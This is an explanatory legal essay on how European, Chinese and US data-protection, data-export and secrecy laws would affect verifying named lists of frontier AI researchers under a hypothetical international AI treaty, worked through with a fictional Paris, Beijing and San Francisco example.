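# Data protection and data-export laws as barriers to verifying lists of AI personnel

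## What would inspectors ask to see, and which laws apply?

Data protection laws restrict what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and data-export laws restrict how information may leave a country. Both would matter to an international agreement limiting frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems) if the agreement required states to declare the names of the people who do that work. Such a *named personnel list* is of little use unless someone can check it, and the obvious way is to compare it with employment records. Those records hold personal information, which European, Chinese and American laws protect in different ways and partly for different reasons.

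No AI treaty of this kind exists. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The incident channel needs no inspectors or staff lists. Any view of how the law would treat a list of AI researchers must therefore be inferred from statutes and from precedents in other fields.

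### Why anyone would want the names

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on computer chips, which inspectors can count. The case for also looking at people starts with the fact that AI progress depends on data and algorithms as well as computing power. If an agreement capped only the chips, better algorithms would keep making each chip more useful. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that the experiments behind those algorithms can be very small. Scher cites a 2025 calculation by Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

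Scher puts the number of relevant people at thousands if it includes only technical staff at frontier AI companies, and at tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and every employee of an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. The teams behind individual systems are smaller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors publicly credited by OpenAI for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft staff), 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google DeepMind for Gemini.

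Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty to that end. Its Article IX, in the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives each state a domestic agency that keeps up "awareness of and relationships with" researchers whose work lies close to the banned topics, and that can impose penalties. A division of the treaty's international body then develops ways to verify the ban. These could include:

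- interviews with people who used to work on banned topics or who now work on neighbouring ones
- monitoring of the same people's "employment status and whereabouts"
- auditors embedded in high-risk organisations, such as former AI research organisations.

States must assist. The article addresses privacy in half a sentence, which says the division should withhold sensitive details where it can when it reports to the treaty's executive council, to protect "the privacy and secrets of individuals and Parties."

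The article does not mention a list of names, but nobody can monitor a person's employment status without knowing who the person is, so some register of researchers has to exist, whether one international list or many national ones. Monitoring "whereabouts" goes much further than monitoring employment, since a payroll record shows where someone works but not where they are this week. It is probably the word in the article that a privacy lawyer would attack first. The promise of confidentiality covers what goes into the reports, but not who may collect the information, how long they may keep it, or what a researcher can do about a wrong entry, all of which data protection law regulates.

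Scher's 2026 paper catalogues 28 candidate verification mechanisms. A personnel list is not one of them, but Scher expects that an agreement would first require organisations and individuals who pose a significant risk of doing banned research to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Several of the mechanisms depend on knowing who these people are. Inspectors might interview researchers, perhaps with officials from the researcher's own country overseeing the conversation. They might also oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, collect periodic statements of compliance signed by five or more employees from different divisions, or call for selected records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility and to see its records.

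Scher also warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use such mechanisms for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and surveillance overreach, and that the mechanisms could leak security-sensitive information. A named list showing who builds a country's most advanced AI systems, and for whom, would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit or threaten. It would also help the researchers' own government if it wanted to stop them from travelling or changing jobs.

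### Doubts about what a list can prove

Opinion on personnel-based verification has been mixed from the start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective and well precedented. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. The most sceptical account came in 2025 from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, described the monitoring of relevant people as "likely infeasible". (Scher is among the co-authors of that report too, though it notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.)

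Harack and colleagues mainly argue that negative claims are hard to verify. Inspectors can confirm that 500 declared researchers exist and do roughly what their state has declared, but they cannot confirm that there are no others, and the state has almost no way to prove it. Nor can the state easily show that it has left the declared researchers alone, since it could influence them through loyalty tests or threats that no inspector would see. Closer monitoring would reduce these doubts, but it would also produce detailed information about key staff, which is itself a target for espionage. Harack and colleagues point out that even a home or workplace address may be a national-security matter if the person is important enough. They conclude that effort might be better spent on hardware, where a complete inventory is comparatively easy.

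This is a strong objection to treating a list as proof of compliance, but a much weaker one to having a list at all. As Harack and colleagues themselves point out, verification usually starts with declarations of people, sites and objects, and other methods then look for omissions. A state that leaves a researcher off its list has made a specific false statement that a whistleblower or a tax record can expose, whereas without a list there would be no statement to disprove. Still, comparing the list with employment records can only catch omissions at employers the inspectors know about, so it would miss a secret laboratory with a secret payroll.

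Automation is the more serious long-run worry. Baker and colleagues note that AI systems could reduce the number of people AI development needs, and with it the number who might talk. They expect some people to remain, for instance as organisational leaders, data-centre staff and overseers of deployed systems. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement enters into force, "perhaps all of it". Once AI systems are good enough at research, a covert project would need computing power but hardly any experts, so inspectors would learn less from a list of experts. Legislatures might need years to make named lists lawful, and the lists would be losing value during that time. But Scher thinks intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than intensive monitoring of people.

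*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest work on the US-China case, leaves the matter open. It sorts verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and checking a staff list would presumably belong to the first. Shih, Song and colleagues write that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they expect workable arrangements to need further testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

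### Three developers and 1,500 names

Suppose an agreement is in force that covers three fictional developers, in Paris, Beijing and San Francisco. Each declares 500 researchers and gives each one's name, birth date, role and start date. France, China and the United States, the *declaring states*, submit the lists and are responsible for their accuracy. An international body, the *inspectorate*, checks the lists. Its inspectors want to compare them with the developers' payrolls and with the files of the public bodies that collect social-insurance contributions.

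Payroll is a good test because people expect to be paid, which makes it hard to keep a real employee off the books for long. A public body holds social-insurance files, so the developer cannot quietly edit them, although the state can. Inspectors would look for mismatches between these records and the list. Someone who draws a salary in a research department but is not on the list may belong on it. Someone on the list who draws no salary may be on secondment from another employer, or may have been added to inflate it. If the developer's contributions for a researcher stopped in March but the June list still has the name, inspectors will want to know where that person went. Birth dates let them tell apart people who share a name.

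The records contain much more than the inspectors need. The list has four facts about each researcher, but a payroll file may also include salary, bank details and sick leave, and a social-insurance file may show every earlier employer. A few concepts determine what the law allows, and the example illustrates each of them.

*Personal data* means information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The term in Chinese law is "personal information". All four columns of the list qualify. The information need not be private, so a researcher's name is personal data even if it appears on a dozen published papers. Replacing names with staff numbers would change little for the developer, which holds the key and can reverse the swap. A bare headcount, such as the statement that the Paris developer employs 500 researchers, is not personal data, which is a large part of the appeal of using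 headcounts instead of names.

The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The Paris developer is the controller of its payroll, and the social-insurance body of its own files. If a French ministry collects the developer's list and turns it into a national declaration, the ministry becomes a controller as well. Data protection law places its duties mainly on controllers, so it matters who the controller is at each handover.

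A controller needs a *legal basis*, a reason in law that permits a use of personal data. The Paris developer's legal basis for paying its staff does not cover showing the payroll to international inspectors, because that is a new purpose that its researchers did not have in mind when they provided their bank details.

A *transfer* takes place when someone sends personal data, or makes it available, to a recipient abroad or to an international organisation. France makes a transfer when it forwards the list to the inspectorate, even if the inspectorate's offices are in France, because the inspectorate is an international organisation. European law requires a permission for the transfer, called a *transfer ground*, in addition to the legal basis. Because making data available can count as a transfer, these rules may still apply if inspectors only read the records on a screen.

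A *blocking provision* forbids people in a country to give data to foreign authorities without their own government's approval. Chinese law contains such provisions, so a developer's personnel manager in Beijing who opened the payroll at an inspector's request, without approval, could be breaking the law. When the Chinese government submits the list itself, it can give the approval. Problems are more likely to arise afterwards, when inspectors ask the company a follow-up question and want an answer the same day.

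### Privacy, export control and secrecy

A government that tells the inspectorate "our law forbids this" could mean any of three kinds of law, and a concession that satisfies one may not satisfy the other two.

Privacy law protects the researcher, so it can obstruct verification even when the government is keen to cooperate. France might have negotiated the treaty and still face a complaint from one of the 500 that the list exposes them to foreign surveillance, or that it wrongly describes them as a frontier researcher. Harack and colleagues, who say they do not fully explore the position of individuals, suggest that safeguards good enough for militaries and intelligence agencies could in most cases protect personal information too. This is a reasonable claim about secrecy, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because data protection law is only partly about secrecy. An inspectorate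 could keep the list secret and still use it for a purpose nobody had authorised, or refuse to correct a mistake in it.

The export laws relevant here protect the state. China, for instance, requires a government security assessment before the export of *important data*, a legal category covering data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest. One researcher's start date is trivial, but the roles and start dates of 500 researchers in Beijing would show how a leading developer divides its staff and which teams it has been building up, and an official might well regard that as sensitive. If all 500 agreed to be on the list, their consent would go some way towards meeting a privacy objection, but it could not settle this one, because they cannot waive the state's interest. The government can, and presumably would if it wanted the treaty.

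Secrecy law protects facts that a state has classified. Suppose a dozen of the San Francisco developer's researchers spend part of the week on a classified defence project. Their entries in the "role" column may be secret, and filling them in truthfully could be a crime. Neither the researchers' consent nor an export permission would make the disclosure legal. Nor would national-security exemptions, which take some government activity out of data protection law but do not declassify anything. The government could declassify the entries or negotiate a vaguer description of the job, but a vaguer description would give inspectors a weaker check on the people they may be most curious about.

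## Can a European employer lawfully disclose its staff list?

A European employer probably cannot lawfully disclose its staff list at present. The Paris developer would need an EU or French law requiring or at least allowing it to disclose its 500 names, and without a treaty no legislature has had a reason to pass one. The obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Anyone who sends personal data from the EU to a foreign authority or an international organisation has to pass a two-step test. *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020), published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, explains the test. The sender first needs a legal basis for the disclosure and must follow the regulation's general principles. It then needs a transfer ground.

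The example involves at least three disclosures. The developer gives its list to a French ministry, the ministry passes it to the inspectorate, and the social-insurance body opens its files to whoever checks the list. Each of these controllers needs its own legal basis, unless a national-security exemption applies. Article 6 of the GDPR offers six, and the EU's highest court confirmed that these are the only ones in a case brought on behalf of German teachers, *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023).

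### Consent and other weak options

A developer could ask its researchers for consent, but consent is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB, in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), considers that unlikely when the person asking is their employer. It allows exceptions, such as when a film crew works in an office and staff who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere. Researchers asked to join a treaty list have no comparable alternative. If one refuses, the developer must either leave them off, which makes the list incomplete, or name them anyway, which makes asking for consent pointless. People can also withdraw consent later. If 15 of the 500 researchers did so, inspectors would have 485 names and no way to tell an objector from a researcher whom the developer was hiding.

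The developer could instead write disclosure into its employment contracts, but the contract basis covers only what is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. A researcher can do the job and be paid without an inspector seeing the payroll. In *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), the EDPB rules this basis out for companies answering requests from authorities outside the EU. The guidelines concern foreign states, so applying them to an international inspectorate is an inference, but the same Article 6 test applies in both cases.

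A lawyer might also rely on the legal basis of protecting someone's vital interests, since the treaty would exist to prevent a catastrophe. The EDPB's example is a request for data about an abducted child. A controller that uses one person's data to protect other people should in principle rely on this basis only when it plainly has no other, and a state that can sign a treaty can also pass a law to provide another basis.

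Legitimate interests are a more promising argument for the developer, though still a weak one. The developer would have to show that disclosure is necessary for a real interest, such as avoiding a penalty, and that the researchers' interests and rights do not outweigh it. The EDPB accepts legitimate interests as a basis for answering foreign authorities' requests only in exceptional circumstances. In earlier advice on law-enforcement requests, it concluded that people's rights would outweigh a company's wish to avoid foreign sanctions. It also cites a 2023 judgment concerning Meta, under which a company cannot rely on this basis to stockpile data unrelated to its business in case the police ask for them. A register kept only for inspectors would look rather similar, although treaty verification is not police work. Public authorities cannot use this basis when performing their tasks, so it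 would not help the ministry or the social-insurance body.

### Why a demand from inspectors is not enough

The realistic legal bases are therefore legal obligation for the developer and public task for the two public bodies. Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, the obligation or task must be based on EU law or the law of a member state to which the controller is subject. A letter from an inspectorate is not such a law, and the EDPB holds that a foreign authority's request is not in itself a legal basis.

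The EDPB accepts that an international agreement can make such a request a legal obligation, but only if the agreement is specific enough. It gives the example of an agreement that is too vague because it leaves out the matters listed in Article 6(3), which include the types of data, the people concerned, the recipients and the storage period. The article on research in MIRI's draft treaty doesn't mention a list of names, so it would probably be too vague. The lawyer Thomas Helbing makes a similar point about statutes in *Legal Obligation (Article 6(1)(c) GDPR)*. He writes that the law must order the use of data itself, not merely set an aim that can be achieved only by using data. So a French law telling developers to "cooperate with verification" would not be enough, but one telling them to submit the name and role of everyone in certain defined jobs by 1 June probably would be.

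Sending all requests through the ministry is slower than approaching the company directly, but legally much easier. Where an agreement provides only for cooperation between governments, the EDPB advises a company to refer foreign authorities to its own government. In 2025 the EDPB knew of few agreements that let foreign authorities approach companies directly, and its one example, a protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime, was not yet in force. Inspectors would therefore need an unusual treaty to put follow-up questions to the Paris developer themselves.

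The ministry and the social-insurance body would each have to show that they were performing a task in the public interest with a basis in EU or French law. One law can cover many uses of data, so the French parliament would not have to vote on every inspection. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended its version to also accept "relevant international law" as the basis for a public task, which the EU version does not.

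### Using payroll files for a new purpose

A developer needs more than a legal basis to disclose its payroll. Under the GDPR's principle of *purpose limitation*, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. The principle also applies to public files, such as the income records a tax office keeps to tax people and the earnings records a social-insurance body keeps to work out contributions and benefits. A controller that wants to reuse data must consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the reuse could affect people, and what safeguards exist.

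Reusing personal data for verification does badly on most of the factors in the compatibility assessment. People who pay into a pension do not expect foreign inspectors to read their contribution records, and disclosure could draw the attention of a foreign intelligence service to them. However, a controller can skip the assessment if EU or national law provides for the reuse and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests listed in Article 23, which include national security.

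The principle of *data minimisation* then limits disclosure to what the purpose requires. No court or regulator has applied it to a list of AI researchers, so the right-hand column below is an estimate.

| Field | Use to inspectors | What would probably suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Matching the list with other records | Full name |
| Birth date | Telling apart people who share a name | Year of birth, or the full date for large files |
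| Role | Deciding whether the agreement covers the job | One of a few agreed categories |
| Start date | Comparing with the first salary or contribution | Month and year |
| Salary | Confirming that the job is real | "Paid" or "not paid" for each month |
| Sick leave | Explaining a gap in pay | "On leave", without the reason |
| Earlier employers | Tracing people who have moved | Only employers that the agreement covers |
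| Bank details, marital status | None | Nothing |

How much personal data inspectors need depends partly on which file they search. A year of birth will usually distinguish two Marie Durands on one company's payroll, but the national social-insurance file may contain hundreds, so inspectors would need the full date of birth to search it. Better still, the social-insurance body could run the search itself and return only the discrepancies.

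Some payroll data are subject to a stricter rule. Article 9 prohibits the use of data that reveal, among other things, a person's health, religion or trade union membership, unless a specific exception applies. Sick leave records reveal something about health, deductions for union dues identify union members, and German payrolls record church tax, which indicates religion. One exception covers duties under employment and social-security law, but an AI treaty is unlikely to count as either. Another, for substantial public interest, again requires EU or national law. Inspectors don't need this information, so it is sensible to remove it before they see the file.

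### Telling the researchers

Researchers have a right to know what is happening to their data. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *The GDPR's Six Legal Bases for Data Processing* that a controller must tell people its legal basis when it collects data from them. Article 13 imposes that duty and also requires the developer to inform its staff before it uses their data for a new purpose. Under Article 14, organisations that get data from someone else, as the ministry would, must also inform the people concerned, unless a law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects those people.

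A government that used that exception to keep the list secret would lose a useful check on it. Researchers who receive a notice can correct a wrong job category before it causes an international dispute. If others do the same work as their listed colleagues but receive no notice, they will realise they were left out, and a few may tell an inspector.

These duties could soon become lighter. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member governments agreed their position on the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their version would keep the definition of personal data and simplify the duty to inform people in some "low risk" situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Sending researchers' names to an international inspectorate would be hard to describe as low risk. The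 Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own position, so the current GDPR still applies.

### Employment rules and works councils

Article 88 lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by statute or through collective agreements. A member state might use it to adopt a rule about staff lists, but the Court of Justice has left national lawmakers little discretion.

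The German teachers' case began during the pandemic, when schools in the state of Hesse streamed lessons to pupils' homes. The education ministry required consent from pupils or their parents but not from teachers. It relied on a state law that allowed the use of staff data where "necessary" for the employment relationship, and the teachers' staff committee sued. The Court of Justice held that a rule under Article 88 cannot simply repeat the GDPR's general conditions, as Hesse's appeared to do. Such a rule must have content of its own and include specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and rights, with particular attention to transparency, transfers within corporate groups and workplace monitoring. National courts must disregard a rule that doesn't meet these requirements, unless it qualifies as a legal basis under Article 6(3).

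The second case is closer to the Paris example because it involved sending staff records abroad. In 2017 a German company began copying employee data to its American parent's server to test new personnel software. Its agreement with its works council, the elected body that represents staff, allowed it to send mainly names, staff numbers, start dates, workplaces and work contact details. The chairman of the works council complained that the company had also sent salary details, tax and national insurance numbers, nationality and marital status. He added that dummy data would have been enough for a test. The same argument would apply to a trial run of list-matching software. In *MK v K GmbH* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2024), the court held that an agreement with a works council does not exempt anyone from Articles 5, 6 and 9 of the GDPR, which contain the general principles, the legal bases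 and the rules on sensitive data. It also held that national judges may fully review whether each use of data is necessary, and that the employer and works council may not weaken employees' protection for economic or practical reasons, however well they know the workplace.

The chairman eventually received €200 for losing control of his data, according to *Germany*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. At that rate, all 500 Paris researchers would receive €100,000 in total, which a frontier developer could easily afford. An order from the regulator to stop sending the list would damage verification far more.

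A works council therefore could not make the list lawful by agreeing to it. An agreement at one company would not bind the ministry or the social-insurance body either. A works council could usefully negotiate practical matters, such as how staff receive notice and who helps them dispute an entry. It is also uncertain whether a treaty declaration counts as use of data "in the employment context", as Article 88 requires. Drafters would be safer relying on Article 6(3) and borrowing the safeguards of Article 88.

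### What a French law would have to contain

To get the Paris list through the first step, the French parliament would have to be unusually precise. Going by Article 6(3), the two judgments and the EDPB's advice on international agreements, the law would need at least:

- a duty on particular kinds of employer to submit the list, with a definition of frontier AI work clear enough for a personnel manager to apply
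- the exact fields, with health, union membership and other sensitive data left out
- a single purpose, checking declarations under the agreement, and a ban on other uses such as tax enforcement or deciding who may travel
- authority for the ministry to collect and forward the list, and for the tax office and social-insurance body to answer specified queries about it
- the permitted recipients, and a maximum time for which they may keep the data
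- notice to each researcher, a procedure for correcting mistakes, and a remedy if someone misuses the data.

The law must also be proportionate to its aim, and it would be most vulnerable in court on this point. A researcher challenging it would ask why a headcount was not enough, and could cite Harack and colleagues' view that a state has almost no way to prove that it has declared everyone. If the list cannot establish compliance, the government will struggle to show that it is necessary for that purpose. The government would do better to make the narrower argument that names allow inspectors to catch particular false statements, which a headcount rarely does. That would probably justify disclosing four fields about people in clearly defined jobs, but it would be much harder to justify including every software engineer in France.

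## How can the list leave Europe for an international body?

A precise French law would let the Paris developer give its 500 names to a ministry, but the ministry would still need a legal ground for transferring them to the inspectorate. EU data protection law does not normally bind international organisations, so its transfer rules treat them like foreign countries, wherever they are based. The definition of an international organisation covers any body, however small, that two or more countries set up by agreement.

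### When a disclosure counts as a transfer

The GDPR does not define a transfer. The EDPB filled the gap with three criteria in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), and a disclosure is a transfer only if it meets all of them:

- The sender, or *exporter*, is subject to the GDPR for the use of data in question.
- The exporter sends the data to another controller, or to a firm working on a controller's behalf, or makes the data available to them in some other way.
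- The recipient, or *importer*, is an international organisation or is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

The developer and the ministry are both in France, so the developer's report to the ministry is not a transfer. The ministry's declaration to the inspectorate meets all three criteria for a transfer, unless a national-security exemption takes the ministry's work outside the GDPR. Whether checking the social-insurance body's files involves a transfer depends on who searches them. If French officials do, no transfer takes place until they tell the inspectorate about a discrepancy concerning a particular person.

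In an EDPB example, an employee of a Polish company who opens its files on his laptop during a business trip abroad makes no transfer, because he is part of the company. By the same reasoning, a French official could carry the list to the inspectorate's headquarters, and the transfer would begin only when she showed it to an inspector. Displaying data on a screen counts as a transfer, so view-only access does not avoid the rules. People who disclose their own data are not exporters, so a researcher could describe her own job to an inspector without making a transfer. A personnel manager who answered for the developer about her colleagues would make one.

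### The European Patent Organisation's example

The most convenient ground would be an adequacy decision under Article 45. If the Commission adopted one for the inspectorate, ministries and companies could send it personal data without further permission. The first adequacy decision for an international organisation came in July 2025 and went to the European Patent Organisation (EPO), which grants European patents, according to McGrath and Campinos' *Joint statement* (2025). Senders to the EPO now need no additional safeguards such as standard contract clauses, according to Inside Privacy's *Adequacy decision for the European Patent Organisation*. The Commission has since renewed its decisions on the United Kingdom, according to EU Reporter's *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025), and adopted one on Brazil, according to LexisNexis' *Commission adopts adequacy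 decision on Brazil's data protection regime*, but those decisions cover countries, not international organisations.

The EPO needed an adequacy decision even though it has its seat in Munich and its 39 member states include every EU country, so a European location makes little difference. In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025), the European Commission assessed whether the EPO's protection was "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The rules need not be identical. The Commission looks at the substance of people's rights, how well the system works in practice, and public authorities' access to the data. The EPO's rules closely follow those that bind the EU's own institutions, and they define personal data exactly as the GDPR does. The organisation has a data protection officer and a Data Protection Board, and people can enforce the rules through independent bodies.

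The Commission began the formal procedure on 4 March 2025, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), and adopted the decision on 15 July. That was quick, but the EPO had existed since 1977 and had worked under its current rules for several years. A new inspectorate would have no track record for the Commission to examine. It would also be a more worrying recipient, because the Paris researchers would have no choice about sending their details, whereas inventors send theirs to the EPO to get patents. The United States and China would presumably help govern the inspectorate, so the Commission would have to consider what those governments could learn from the inspectorate's files.

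An adequacy decision can also be lost. The renewed British decisions expire on 27 December 2031 unless the Commission extends them, and the Court of Justice has twice struck down decisions covering the United States. The inspectorate could reasonably aim for an adequacy decision within its first decade, but France could not rely on one for the first declaration.

### Writing the safeguards into the treaty

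Article 46(2)(a) is a better starting point. It allows transfers under a legally binding and enforceable instrument between public bodies, without a regulator's authorisation. A treaty is such an instrument, so the agreement that requires the names could also permit their export, as long as it protects the people named. The EDPB considers it best to put detailed data protection clauses in the treaty itself. If that isn't possible, it strongly recommends at least a general clause in the main text, with the details in an annex. MIRI's draft article on research has only half a sentence on privacy, which would not be nearly enough.

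Guidelines 2/2020 set out the minimum content. The right-hand column below applies it to the Paris list, which no regulator has done.

| Safeguard | What the EDPB expects | Possible clause for the list |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Specific purposes; the sender hears of any other compatible use first and may oppose it | Only checking declarations under the agreement |
| Retention | A maximum period, unless law or the organisation's rules already set one | Deletion a fixed time after someone leaves frontier work |
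| Accuracy | Each side promptly tells the other about errors | Corrections reach the ministry's copy and the inspectorate's |
| Onward sharing | None as a rule; otherwise prior authorisation from the sender and equal protection by the recipient | Member governments receive totals and conclusions |
| Individual rights | Access, correction and deletion, with individual notice | A letter to each researcher, since a website notice is not enough |
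| Automated decisions | As a general rule, software alone makes no decision with legal effects for a person | An official reviews each mismatch before the inspectorate acts on it |
| Supervision | An independent body whose decisions bind the recipient | A data protection board inside the inspectorate |
| Redress | A court, or an equally independent and binding substitute | Arbitration, with compensation |

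The limit on onward sharing makes it harder to reassure other governments, which is the purpose of verification. An American diplomat told only that the Paris list has been verified may ask for the evidence. The EDPB's rule concerns recipients "not bound by the agreement", so a lawyer might argue that the other parties to the treaty may see the names. But those parties would then have to provide the same safeguards, and France would have to assess whether American and Chinese laws on government access let them do so. Making the inspectorate the only recipient would be safer. If a mismatch led to a formal accusation, however, the name might be part of the evidence. The EDPB allows an agreement to define exceptional cases for sharing, such as legal claims, and a narrow clause of that kind could cover formal disputes under the treaty.

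Treaty drafters may restrict individual rights to protect national security and other important public interests, if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and lasts only as long as the reason for it. That might justify a delay in telling a researcher that inspectors are asking why she disappeared from the list, but it would hardly justify never telling any of the 500 that the list exists. The right to object needs particular care because, if researchers could use it to remove themselves, inspectors would face the same gaps as under a system based on consent.

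Redress is harder, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Suppose the inspectorate wrongly records that a Paris researcher worked on a banned project, and the error costs her a job. She can sue the French ministry over its own mistakes, but she probably can't sue the inspectorate. The EDPB accepts a substitute for court, with binding arbitration as its main example, if it gives her guarantees equivalent to the EU Charter's right to an effective remedy and a fair trial. It also suggests that the public body that sent the data could agree to pay any damages an independent review establishes. The researcher could then collect damages in France for the inspectorate's error. Public bodies that plan to rely on such a substitute should consult their regulator before concluding the agreement.

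A suspension clause would probably be the hardest to negotiate. The EDPB requires that the sender be able to stop transfers if the recipient cannot apply the safeguards or if the two sides cannot settle a dispute. If transfers stop because of a dispute, the recipient must return or delete the data. A privacy regulator will find this obvious, but the other parties could see it as a way to escape the treaty. France could stop declaring names over one mishandled complaint, and they would struggle to tell whether it was acting on principle or evading its obligations. The treaty could limit the damage by requiring France to supply other information during a suspension, such as headcounts from independent auditors.

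### Two weaker permissions

If states choose a non-binding political understanding, or sign a treaty without enough data protection provisions, the ministry could use Article 46(3)(b), which permits transfers under an administrative arrangement, typically a memorandum between two public bodies. The arrangement must still give the people listed effective rights and redress. The French data protection regulator, the CNIL, would have to authorise it, after consulting its European counterparts where the rules require. Any other EU country sending a list would need authorisation from its own regulator.

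A non-binding memorandum cannot create rights by itself, so the EDPB wants assurances that the organisation's internal rules already provide them, or else specific commitments with procedures for carrying them out. If the rules lack those rights, it prefers a binding agreement. A brand-new inspectorate is therefore a poor candidate for a memorandum, which would be more useful later, for instance to add a new type of record to a system that already has sound rules.

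The last resort is Article 49(1)(d), a derogation for transfers "necessary for important reasons of public interest". EU or national law must recognise the interest, and a treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe could probably meet that requirement. The sender needs none of the Article 46 safeguards, which is why the EDPB reads the derogations narrowly, as mainly covering occasional, non-repetitive transfers. France files its list every June and updates it every quarter, so its transfers are regular and repetitive.

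The article's wording sets no limit on how often a public body may use this derogation, so repeated use is arguably allowed. The United Nations (2022) asked the EDPB to issue guidelines confirming that no limit applies to public-interest transfers to UN organisations, but two years later the UN was still waiting for them. A court might accept the UN's reading, but a government would be unwise to rely on that for a permanent reporting system. The derogation is better suited to a one-off request, such as when inspectors ask where a researcher went after leaving the developer.

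### Why the employer should report to a ministry

Guidelines 2/2020 cover only transfers from one public body to another, so the Paris developer would need a different legal ground to send its list straight to the inspectorate. Companies usually rely on the Commission's standard contract clauses, but these are unlikely to help. The Commission wrote the existing clauses for commercial recipients. In 2024 it was working on a set for international organisations, but Talus (2024), the EDPB's chair, described that set as covering transfers by processors, firms that handle data on someone else's behalf. The developer is a controller, so the new set would probably not cover its transfer.

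Reporting to the ministry solves this problem, because the developer hands over the list inside France and the ministry can then rely on the treaty to send it to the inspectorate. But the ministry could quietly delete a name before sending the list, which is a problem for verification. The safeguards partly remedy this, because a researcher with a right of access can ask the inspectorate whether it holds her entry. If it doesn't, either the developer or the ministry would have to explain why.

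A treaty could legally allow companies to send the list directly to an international body. In its final guidelines on Article 48, adopted in June 2025, the EDPB accepts that a treaty may provide for cooperation between companies and foreign authorities, and may itself be the legal ground for the transfer if it contains the required safeguards. The safeguards can also be in a separate binding instrument.

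Under Article 48, a judgment or decision by a foreign court or authority that requires someone to hand over personal data can have effect in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state. The EDPB interprets "decision" to include any official request from a foreign authority, whatever the authority calls it and whatever it wants the data for. The article does not itself permit any transfer. But it is milder than a blocking provision, because a company with a legal basis and a transfer ground may answer a request even when no agreement makes it enforceable.

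Article 48 refers to authorities of a "third country" and does not mention international organisations, so it appears not to cover a request from the inspectorate. The other transfer rules would still apply, so the developer would gain little. The distinction would matter more if the agreement had states inspect one another instead of creating an inspectorate, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. Article 48 would then plainly cover an American official's request to the Paris developer.

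A multinational developer may also need to transfer names between its own companies. Suppose the San Francisco developer has a French subsidiary with 40 researchers, and Washington orders the parent to declare its staff worldwide. The EDPB considers this order outside Article 48 because it is addressed to a company in the requesting country. But the subsidiary still makes a transfer when it sends the 40 names to its parent. An adequacy decision may permit the transfer, depending on its scope, but the subsidiary also needs a legal basis for sharing the names. It can't rely on the American order as a legal obligation, because the obligation must arise under EU or French law. The agreement could avoid the problem by having each state declare the researchers who work there, so France would declare the 40.

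### Immunity and outside supervision

The EDPB bases its demand for independent supervision on European human rights law, including Opinion 1/15, a 2017 ruling by the Court of Justice on airline passenger records. The UN regards much of this as interference. In *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law on the Activities of UN System Organizations* (2024), the UN's legal counsel, Miguel de Serpa Soares, told the EDPB that all data held by UN organisations are inviolable and that only the organisations' own rules may govern them.

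Both sides agree that the GDPR does not apply directly to the UN, but they disagree about what Serpa Soares calls "indirect application". A European ministry or company that believes it must protect the data it sends will ask the UN to accept conditions on storage, sharing and complaints. If enough senders do this, EU law ends up governing the UN's files. Serpa Soares argues that this breaches the immunities in Articles 100 and 105 of the UN Charter, and that under Article 103 the Charter prevails over the EU's treaties.

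Talus replied in May 2024 that EU law binds the exporters, who must follow the transfer rules whoever the recipient is. She said the EDPB already accepts supervision and redress by bodies other than national regulators and courts. She added that the draft contract clauses, which the UN had strongly objected to, would be optional and that international organisations had asked for them.

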